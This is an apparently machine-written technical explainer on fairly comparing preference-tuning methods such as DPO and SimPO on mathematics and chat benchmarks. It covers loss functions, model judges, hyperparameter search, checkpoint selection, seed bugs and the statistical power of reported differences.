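# Comparing preference-tuned language models on mathematics and chat: benchmarks, model judges and statistical tests

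## What preference tuning is and how its results are scored

Preference tuning trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair labeled. Developers use it late in building a chat model to shape qualities, such as tone, that can't be checked against an answer key. There are many methods, and researchers usually support a new one with results from two kinds of test. The first uses mathematics problems with known answers. The second uses everyday open-ended requests, and a second language model picks the better of two replies to each.

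### From base model to preference pairs

A chat model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the 2009 calendar.

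Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers keep the next-token objective but switch the data to questions followed by good answers, until the model replies in that form. The result is the starting checkpoint for preference tuning. (Many current models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which is a separate technique.)

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of answers to copy but none of answers to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the better answers from a dialogue dataset and tracked the probability it gave to the worse ones. The probability of the worse answers rose along with that of the better answers, and sometimes ended up higher.

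A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (winner and loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic way to make a pair, in which a person picks the better of two answers sampled from the starting checkpoint. Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers often use a reward model instead. This is a network that scores answers, usually trained on earlier preferences. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting checkpoint, scored them with a reward model, and kept the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

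In most of the popular public datasets, according to Lambert, a strong language model rates the answers. UltraFeedback was the first prominent example. For two 2025 models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, every chosen answer came from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and every rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B), so the label depends on which model wrote the answer and nobody has to compare the two texts. "Preferred" therefore means preferred by a particular labeller. If a language model labels the training pairs and a similar one later judges the test answers, some of the measured improvement may just be agreement between the two models.

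### The DPO and SimPO losses

A loss is a number that training pushes down. DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets its loss from an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The earlier approach fitted a reward model to the labels and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting checkpoint. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best possible model under that objective satisfies

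$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{with } h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The log-ratio $h(y)$ is positive when the tuned model makes answer $y$ likelier than the starting checkpoint did. The awkward term $Z(x)$, which nobody can afford to compute, depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and with it goes the need for a separate reward model. What remains is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

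$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi$. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\theta$ are the model's adjustable weights. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the model in training closer to the reference model.

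For example, the reference model might give the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected answer −60. At the start, the trained model is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Some steps later, the trained model gives −48 and −63. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, the gap is 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.47$. Because only the gap affects the loss, it would be the same if the trained model had gone to −51 and −66, making both answers less likely than at the start. Lambert reports that DPO runs often do lower both probabilities.

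SimPO drops the reference model. Meng and colleagues argue that a finished model writes its answers without any reference model at hand, so training should work on the quantity that guides the writing, roughly the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

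$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen answer should lead the rejected one, and $\beta$ now only scales the difference. Meng and colleagues suggest a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Without the division by length, their models produced long, repetitive text.

The two losses can disagree about the same pair. Suppose the chosen answer above has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 60. Their total log-probabilities of −48 and −63 then average −1.20 and −1.05 per token, so the rejected answer is more likely per token. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the number inside $\sigma$ is −1.3, so SimPO treats the pair as badly wrong even though DPO treats it as more right than wrong. Meng and colleagues found that average log-probability reversed the ranking of nearly half the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly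 by DPO's own measure.

Three other methods appear in most comparisons. IPO, from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues' *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error that pulls the gap towards a fixed target. It does this because, under DPO, a pair with unanimous labels pushes the gap towards infinity whatever the value of $\beta$. KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues' *KTO* (2024), learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. ORPO, from Hong and colleagues, adds a small penalty on the rejected answer to the supervised fine-tuning loss, so it needs neither a reference model nor a separate training stage.

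### Two kinds of score

A mathematics problem has a known answer. A program finds the final answer in the model's text, compares it with the key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the fraction of problems marked 1. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring of closed tasks as straightforward to implement and to trust. A request for a polite letter to a landlord cannot be scored this way, because nobody can list all the good replies in advance.

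Chat benchmarks get round this by comparison. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer the same prompts, and a judge (a language model with instructions to pick the better answer) decides between them. AlpacaEval, the benchmark that Dubois and colleagues studied, has 805 prompts, and its judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one. The win rate of model $m$ over baseline $b$ is the average over prompts:

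$$\text{winrate}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m, z_b, x)\right]$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers to prompt $x$ and $f$ is the judge's preference for $z_m$. If the judge gives plain verdicts, $f$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie. Ten invented prompts show the calculation both ways:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
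| Judge's probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Plain verdict | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

Six wins, three losses and a tie give a win rate of 65%. Using the probabilities behind those verdicts gives 58%, because narrow wins, such as the one on prompt 10, no longer count in full. Swapping the two models would give 35% and 42%. A baseline compared with itself gets 50%.

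A win rate means little unless the baseline is named. Hong and colleagues reported a win rate of 91.41% for their best model on the first version of AlpacaEval, where the baseline was an older OpenAI model, and 12.20% for the same model on the second version, where the baseline was GPT-4 and the judge was also different. If two methods score 58% and 55% against the same baseline, those scores don't measure how often a judge would prefer one method's answer to the other's.

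### How much of a score is luck

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an infinite pool of similar questions. The goal is to estimate the model's average score on the whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between that average and the score on the sampled questions. When each answer is marked 0 or 1, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers and $n$ is the number of questions.

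Suppose method A's model solves 240 of 400 problems (60%) and method B's solves 228 (57%). A's standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/400}$, or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of A's score, from 55.2% to 64.8%. If the test were repeated many times with fresh problems, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true score. B's standard error is 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.5^2}$, or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval for A's 3-point lead therefore runs from −3.8 to +9.8 points, with zero well inside it.

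The significance level is the risk, set before the test, of declaring a difference when none exists. Researchers usually set it at 5%, which here means that a lead is significant only if its 95% interval excludes zero. The interval for A's lead includes zero, so the lead is not significant. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and here it is very low. If A were truly 3 points better, a test of 400 problems would show a significant lead only about 14% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the methods are equal. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 4,200 problems.

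Miller's own example for a 3-point difference requires 969 questions. It needs fewer questions because it compares the two models question by question, which removes the noise from differences in question difficulty, and because it assumes no randomness in the answers. (The 969 figure is also slightly wrong, because the correlation Miller assumes implies a variance of 1/12 for the differences, not 1/9, which would lower it to about 730.) Answers usually do involve randomness, since developers tend to have models sample their replies. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, points out that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

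### From "scored higher" to "is better"

A higher score is not enough to show that method A is better than method B, because the training, test set, marking or judge may be flawed, or the difference may be due to chance.

Training is probably the easiest to overlook, because the reader sees only the finished models. On the small model Phi-2, Hong and colleagues reported an AlpacaEval 2 score of 6.35% for ORPO and 0.78% for DPO. But their DPO run on Llama-2 produced text they could not evaluate, which suggests that something was wrong with the DPO side. Meng and colleagues started both methods from the same checkpoint and searched for good settings for each. On Llama-3-Base they got the opposite order, with 15.5% for DPO and 10.6% for ORPO. SimPO did best there, with 20.3%, yet Meta's Llama-3-Instruct scored 25.3% before any of this tuning. These results fit well with Lambert's view that the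 choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

The choice of test set can change which method scores higher, even when the models are the same. In Meng and colleagues' runs on Mistral-Instruct, SimPO beat a variant called CPO on AlpacaEval, 34.8% to 28.8%, but lost to it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 more technical prompts, 21.0% to 22.6%. A mathematics test may also include problems that were in the training data. If tuning changes how a model writes its final line, the marking program may miss correct answers and lower the score even though the model's ability hasn't dropped. In chat tests, a judge that favors long or heavily formatted replies can give the win to whichever method produces more of them.

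A small difference between two scores may be due to chance. Hong and colleagues wrote that one of their models outperforms Zephyr β, a DPO-tuned model from the same base, based on scores of 11.33% and 10.99%. They reported standard errors of 0.97 and 0.96. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference of 0.34 has a standard error of 1.36. Both models answered the same prompts, so the true error is probably smaller, but even a correlation of 0.9 between their scores would leave it at 0.43, which is larger than the difference. These errors also leave out variation between training runs, since another training seed would have produced a different model. Ethayarajh and colleagues were more careful when they compared four methods on seven models with between 1.4 and 30 billion parameters. DPO and a simplified form of reinforcement learning matched or beat the other two methods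 at every size, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, the gap was significant only from 13 billion parameters up.

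## Making the training runs comparable

A score measures a finished model, and the tuning method is one of several things that shaped that model. Two teams that both train with DPO can start from different checkpoints, use different preference pairs, try 3 settings or 50, and save a dozen intermediate copies of the model before choosing one to test. If any of these differ between method A and method B, the difference in scores may come from them rather than from the methods.

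All methods should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same preference pairs. The learning rate and $\beta$ should usually be tuned separately for each method, with equal search effort, because a value that suits one loss can ruin another. Researchers can't equalize the effects of chance, but they can measure them by training each method several times.

### The same start and the same pairs

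The starting checkpoint is easy to match, since every run can load the same file. But researchers still have to choose where to start a method like ORPO, which doesn't need a separate supervised stage. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the other methods and found that it did better that way.

Changing the preference data can change scores a lot, even when the method stays the same. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama checkpoint with DPO separately on each of five public datasets, using identical training settings. The five resulting models scored between 76.4% and 82.0% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. On MATH, which uses competition problems, they scored between 14.9% and 22.7%, up from 12.1% for the original checkpoint. These scores would look like a clear ranking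 of methods if the models were labelled with method names instead of dataset names.

The labels in such datasets are also less reliable than they seem. When Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs with an independent reward model, the chosen answer got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. Mislabeled pairs affect some losses more than others, so methods may rank differently on a cleaner dataset.

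In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied both the preference data and the training method. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged each result over 11 benchmarks. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The starting checkpoint scored 56.8, so some datasets made the model worse. They also trained on five of the datasets with PPO, a widely used algorithm for the older approach of reinforcement learning with a reward model. PPO scored higher than DPO on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, or 0.7 on average.

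It's a little unfair to compare 9.5 points for data with 0.7 for method, because the first number is the difference between the best and worst datasets and the second is an average. The worst dataset came from votes on a public chat site, and it sharply lowered the model's safety scores. But the gap remains on the five shared datasets, where DPO's averages differ by 6.3 points. PPO also took more computation than DPO, because it used the same labelled pairs plus all the new answers that the model wrote during training.

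### How much the settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (October 2026) mapped how DPO's results change when only its settings change. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the same examples. Then they ran DPO on about 259,000 pairs, trying 10 to 18 combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) at each model size. They tested the resulting models on four chat benchmarks, scored separately by two judge models from different developers, and seven static benchmarks, scored with fixed answers or rules.

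One of the chat scores is an Elo rating, a scale from chess on which a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$. For the 4B model, the best and worst settings ended about 295 points apart, so the best version should beat the worst 84.5% of the time. DPO's gain over the starting checkpoint was only 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%, and the worst settings scored below that checkpoint. An experimenter who ran a new method at a good setting and DPO at a bad one could therefore report a large win for a method that is no better than DPO.

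The 295-point gap is between the highest and lowest scores in a grid of settings, and Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting only once, so some of the gap must be due to chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain all of it, though. A more serious limit is that they studied only DPO, so we don't know whether SimPO or KTO is more or less sensitive.

The usual way to avoid a search is to copy settings that worked elsewhere, but their results count against this. They ranked nine shared settings by chat score at each model size. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B were similar, and so were those at 4B, 8B and 14B, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Settings transferred even less well when the preference data changed. The table's first row shows the regret from using one dataset's best setting on another. Regret is 0 if that setting was the best of the nine on the new dataset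 and 1 if it was the worst.

| Model size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret from borrowing another dataset's best setting | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation of scores at 30% of training with final scores | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

At 8B and 14B, the borrowed setting was the worst available. Using the default settings for every method is therefore not neutral, because the defaults come from a particular model and dataset and may suit one method but not another.

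The results in the second row are more encouraging. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. After 30% of training, the settings were already in roughly their final order, at least for the smaller models. At 4B, the setting that led at that point also finished first, while the setting that won on the 1.7B model finished last. So an experimenter can try many settings briefly on the target model and finish only the promising runs.

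### Giving each method a fair search

In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues tune more carefully than most. They suggest that earlier work underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported weak results for the older methods. After preliminary tests, they fixed the batch size and the number of passes through the data. They then searched four learning rates for every method, along with each method's own settings, including three values of $\beta$ for DPO and 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO. For one of their models, they also used DPO to find a good sampling temperature (how random the written answers are) and applied it to all the methods, which if anything favors DPO. Even with this tuning, many of the DPO variants did no better than DPO.

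If the search covered every combination, DPO had 12 candidates and SimPO had 48. This difference is defensible because SimPO has two settings of its own where DPO has one, and anyone who uses SimPO will face the same larger search. But a larger search raises a score both by finding better settings and by giving more chances for a lucky measurement.

Suppose the settings make no difference, so that every candidate has a true win rate of 30%, and each measured win rate has an independent error of 1 point. The highest of 12 such scores is 31.6% on average, and the highest of 48 is 32.2%. SimPO, with 48 candidates, would lead by 0.6 points through luck, and both scores would be too high. This effect could easily create an apparent win between two close methods, but it can't explain the main result of Meng and colleagues, who found SimPO 3.6 to 4.8 points ahead of the next best method on win rates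 adjusted for answer length.

Another way is to give every algorithm a search of the same size. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm they varied three settings, with three values each, giving 27 combinations. They picked the best runs by training reward and word overlap with reference texts. A larger model then judged each selected run against the starting checkpoint on 200 prompts, so the judge had no part in the selection.

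DPO won 69% of comparisons on both summarization and a dialogue task about helpfulness and harmlessness. IPO matched it on summarization but won only 51% in dialogue. With 200 prompts, the standard error of such a win rate is about 3.3 points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right about 70% of the time, so the order near the top is still very uncertain. They also used a single 2-billion-parameter model, left out SimPO, and ran a version of DPO that collects new preferences during training. Their record of the search is also flawed, because several of the best runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which isn't one of the three values in the grid they describe. Equal budgets are still the right idea, but readers can only check that the budgets were equal if the list of runs is complete.

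### Choosing which checkpoint to report

A training run saves copies of the model as it goes, and choosing among them adds to the search over settings. Mahadik and colleagues saved a copy every 200 steps, giving 11 per run including the final one, or 198 candidates across 18 settings at 4B. If all of them were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2.7 standard errors. The real figure would be lower, because neighbouring copies are nearly the same model. But with a standard error of 1.5 points, even half that excess would make the chosen model look 2 points better than it is.

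Choosing a checkpoint with the prompts of the final test inflates the result. The chosen checkpoint wins partly because its strengths happen to match those 500 or 800 prompts, and it would score lower on fresh ones.

Testing on new prompts doesn't correct for the judge's biases. If the judge favors bulleted lists, choosing checkpoints with it will favor the ones that write more lists, and they will win again on new prompts scored by the same judge. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) shows how far a judge's scores can diverge from benchmark accuracy. Lee and colleagues tuned small models with a version of DPO in which a judge labels the model's new answers throughout training, then used the same judge to compare the finished model with its starting checkpoint. With a weak judge, win rates often went above 90%, while accuracy on seven standard benchmarks could drop by more than 10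 points. Choosing among a few checkpoints optimizes for the judge's preferences far less than training does, so it should do much less harm, but it distorts the results in the same direction.

Instead of using a judge, developers can hold back some preference pairs and choose the model with the lowest loss on them. This worked badly when Mahadik and colleagues tested it with 1,300 held-out pairs. The chosen model's regret, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.62 on the chat tests and 0.50 on the static ones. At 0.6B, it was the worst of all the candidates for chat.

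The DPO loss depends on $\beta$, so the losses of models trained with different values aren't on the same scale. In the earlier example, the gap between the two log-ratios was 5, which gave a loss of 0.47 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same gap gives a loss of 0.67, although the model separates the two answers equally well. This difference in scale explains only part of the problem. When Mahadik and colleagues compared only models with the same $\beta$, the rank correlation between low loss and good overall results still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size.

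The best training settings also depend on the benchmark. At 4B, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ did best on the static tests, while one five times smaller, $4 \times 10^{-7}$, did best on the chat tests. The rankings of the settings were fairly consistent across the chat tests, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84. For the static tests, the averages ran from −0.10 to 0.27, which is not very surprising for a group that includes school science, physical common sense and following formatting instructions. Ivison and colleagues saw a similar conflict over the length of training. As PPO training went on, scores kept rising on AlpacaEval but fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

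So the rule for choosing a checkpoint has to specify what the checkpoint is selected for, and the experimenter has to write the rule down before seeing any final scores. The rule should also pick one checkpoint per method for both mathematics and chat. If a paper takes the mathematics score from one checkpoint and the chat score from another, its results don't describe any single model.

Selecting settings with one judge and testing with another looks practical for models of 1.7B and up. At these sizes, the two judges in the Qwen3 experiments ranked the nine shared settings almost identically, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98, so a cheaper judge could probably have done the selecting with little loss. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality for either judge to separate. However, judges that agree closely may both reward the same superficial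 features, in which case changing judges won't remove the distortion. Mahadik and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't exclude such shared biases.

A simple version of the rule might be to set aside 300 prompts that don't appear in the final test, score each method's checkpoints on them with a second judge, average that score with accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, and take the top checkpoint for each method. Always taking the last checkpoint is simpler still, and it is fair as long as the same rule applies to every method, though it can put a method that peaks early at a disadvantage.

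### Training seeds and the 20 variants of DPO

Changing only the training seed can make a very large difference to the results. In one set of runs by Oh and colleagues on the small model Gemma-2B, benchmark accuracy changed by an average of −9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 between runs. Runs with some seeds collapsed, while others were fine. If each method is trained only once, the choice of seed could decide the comparison.

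Li (March 2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, aimed to compare methods under strict control, with about 240 runs in a single codebase. All the models were from the Qwen 2.5 Instruct family. The training pairs came from model-written answers to GSM8K's training problems, and the main test was GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. In the largest part of the study, Li trained a 1.5B model with DPO and 19 of its variants, using five seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. None of the variants was significantly better, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes accuracy by about 1 point and that people can safely use plain DPO.

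The estimate of 1 point needs a test that can detect a difference of that size, and five seeds per method are too few. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds, so 1 point is 0.44 standard deviations, not 0.8 as Li states. Even for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, five runs on each side give a power of about 20%, not the 80% that Li claims for effects of 1 point or more.

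Here is the calculation. If both methods have DPO's spread, the standard error of the difference between two averages of $n = 5$ runs is

$$2.27 \times \sqrt{2/5} = 1.44 \text{ points.}$$

With so few runs, the difference must exceed 2.31 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level (1.96 holds only for large samples), so a variant has to lead by 3.3 points. A variant whose true advantage is 3.3 points will reach significance only about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching it, the true advantage has to be about 4.6 points, or 2 standard deviations. A true advantage of 1 point would produce a significant result in fewer than one study in ten, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 80 seeds per method.

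None of this yet corrects for the number of comparisons. Li made 19 and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by 19. This precaution is reasonable, but it raises the true advantage needed for 80% power to nearly 8 points.

Two variants, ORPO and DPOP, scored well above DPO, by 4.1 and 3.9 points. Either lead would have been significant as a single planned comparison. Without the correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points. The best of 19 variants is likely to have been lucky, so it would be premature to claim that ORPO is better. But the experiment can't rule out a 6-point advantage, so it hasn't shown that losses differ by only 1 point. It does show that changing the loss is unlikely to bring a dramatic gain, which agrees with what Meng and colleagues found for many of the same variants.

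### When different seeds give the same run

After the main runs, Li found and reported a problem with the seeds. The code used a standard PyTorch component, DistributedSampler, to shuffle the training examples and divide them among the processors. DistributedSampler has its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer sets it, and the code never passed it the training seed. Every run therefore used the same examples in the same order. The models also started from the same weights, and nothing else in the supervised and preference-tuning runs was random, so training with three seeds only repeated the same run three times.

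One sign of the problem was that DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds (42, 123 and 456). A reader could have mistaken the zero standard deviation for high stability. After the repair, DPO's scores with the same seeds fell to 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. SimPO fell further, from 43.44% to an average of 38.67%. The five methods that Li retrained kept the same order, but DPO's lead over SimPO grew from 7.7 points to 10.4.

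The repair didn't cover every run. In the 20-variant experiment, 12 variants had identical final losses for all five seeds, which Li attributes to the same bug. Yet every variant in the results has a spread in accuracy, ranging from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Identical models that always write their most likely answer should get nearly identical scores, so it's unclear where the spread came from, and Li doesn't explain it. The power calculation above assumes the published spread is correct. If we use the three repaired DPO runs instead, the standard deviation is about 0.75, and five seeds could detect an advantage of about 1.5 points with 80% power. That is much better, but it falls short of the stated 1 point even before the correction.

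This kind of bug takes a minute to catch. If two runs with different seeds have the same losses to the last digit over the first few steps, the seed has no effect.

### SimPO last at 1.5B and first at 7B

The most striking result in Li's study is a reversal between model sizes. These are GSM8K scores in percent:

| | 1.5B (average of 3 repaired seeds) | 7B (one distinct run) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 31.2 | 75.8 |
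| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

SimPO's $\beta$ setting is a likely cause of its poor results at 1.5B. Li writes that each variant ran with its published default settings, but the list of settings gives SimPO a $\beta$ of 0.1, the same as DPO, with $\gamma = 0.5$. SimPO's inventors recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. The same $\beta$ has different effects in the two losses, because SimPO compares averages per token, which differ by far less than the sums over whole answers that DPO compares.

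The number inside SimPO's $\sigma$ turns positive once the chosen answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta$. In the four settings Meng and colleagues chose, this target lies between 0.12 and 0.8, so a typical token of the chosen answer has to be 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely as one of the rejected answer. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the target is 5, and the token has to be about 148 times as likely. Practically no pair will reach this target. The loss then pushes on all pairs with nearly equal force, including those the model already ranks correctly, and the margin no longer serves its purpose. The 11.5-point deficit in the 20-variant experiment was therefore measured at an unsuitable setting and is little evidence of how SimPO performs as its inventors use it.

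The wrong $\beta$ doesn't explain the reversal, because SimPO had the same value at 7B and got the highest score. The 7B runs also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. To test whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained a 3B model with and without it. SimPO scored 6.9% in both cases, below its starting checkpoint's 10.7%. This is decent evidence against LoRA as the cause, but every method scored below 20% at that size.

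There are better reasons to doubt the top of the 7B ranking. Li ran the 7B models before the seed repair and didn't repeat them, so each method has only one distinct run. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points, or 26 of 1,319 problems. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the lead could be due to chance even before we account for variation between seeds. SimPO also falls to fourth of the five methods under a more lenient rule for finding the final answer.

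The general warning that a ranking from small models may not hold for larger ones is more believable than this example of it. Mahadik and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the ranking of DPO's settings between 1.7B and 4B parameters, with different models and data. The two SimPO studies also contradict each other less than they seem to, because the large wins in SimPO's own paper are on chat. On GSM8K, Meng and colleagues report that preference tuning generally lowered scores, and that SimPO sometimes did no better than DPO or did worse.

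### What a fair comparison costs

A fair design takes a lot of compute. Training 12 settings per method for 30% of the full run uses as much compute as 3.6 full runs, and finishing the best three adds 2.1. The winner of that search was probably a little lucky, so the reported score should come from new training runs at the chosen setting, say five with fresh seeds, which brings the total to 10.7 full runs per method. Mahadik and colleagues used 1,578 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train 15 settings of their 8B model, or about 105 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, the design needs roughly 1,100 GPU-hours per method, not counting the judge. Most of that compute goes to the search and the repeated seeds, which a reader of the final table can't see.

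## Choosing mathematics tests and how often to run them

Mathematics tests for language models range from primary-school word problems to questions that take a research mathematician days. A test can separate two tuned models only if each gets a fair number of problems right and a fair number wrong. It should also contain many problems that are new to the models. Several of the most popular tests fail at least one of these requirements.

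### What the tests contain

GSM8K's 1,319 word problems each take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH has 5,000 test problems from American high-school competitions, and most researchers now run a fixed subset of 500 called MATH-500. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

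Researchers treat each year's AIME as a separate test. They also use the AMC, an easier contest whose best entrants qualify for AIME. AMC problems circulate in sets of 40 and 83, so researchers have to say which one they used. Two university-run contests, HMMT and BrUMO, are also used, and their 2025 sets have 30 problems each. Minerva Math has 272 university-level problems.

One more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on a 30-problem test, 0.2 points on MATH-500 and less than 0.1 points on GSM8K.

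### Matching difficulty to the model

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested many small open models with the same set-up. The table gives average scores in percent for three of them. R1-Distill-7B is a Qwen model fine-tuned on long worked solutions generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | R1-Distill-7B |
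|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 39.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1.3 | 12.3 | 52.3 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 19.4 | 34.9 | 40.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 26.2 | 52.8 | 91.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 57.5 | 77.1 | 94.1 |

AIME 2024 is too hard to be useful for comparing versions of the 1.5B model, which got about four answers right in total over ten complete runs. MATH-500 suits that model well, but R1-Distill-7B can improve on it by only about 30 problems.

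A test is best at detecting differences between models when they score near 50%. Suppose that all problems in a test are equally hard and that one tuning method multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.2. A model at 50% then rises to 54.5%, a model at 95% to 95.8%, and a model at 2% to 2.4%. Standard errors are also smaller at 95% and 2%, but not by enough to offset the smaller gains. Detecting the improvement takes nearly six times as many problems at 95% as at 50%, and nearly 12 times as many at 2%.

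Model size is a poor guide to choosing a test. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three years of AIME and one HMMT set. The models averaged 53.5% when they reasoned at length before answering and 15.8% with that mode off. It's safer to run the starting checkpoint once on each candidate test and keep the tests where it scores between about 20% and 80%. By that rule, GSM8K works for many models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, while AIME and HMMT suit small models that reason at length.

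All of these tests are now too easy to separate frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading companies. GSM8K and MATH had largely stopped separating them by November 2024, when the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI added a harder Tier 4 in July 2025. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, the best score at that time was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem that no model had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

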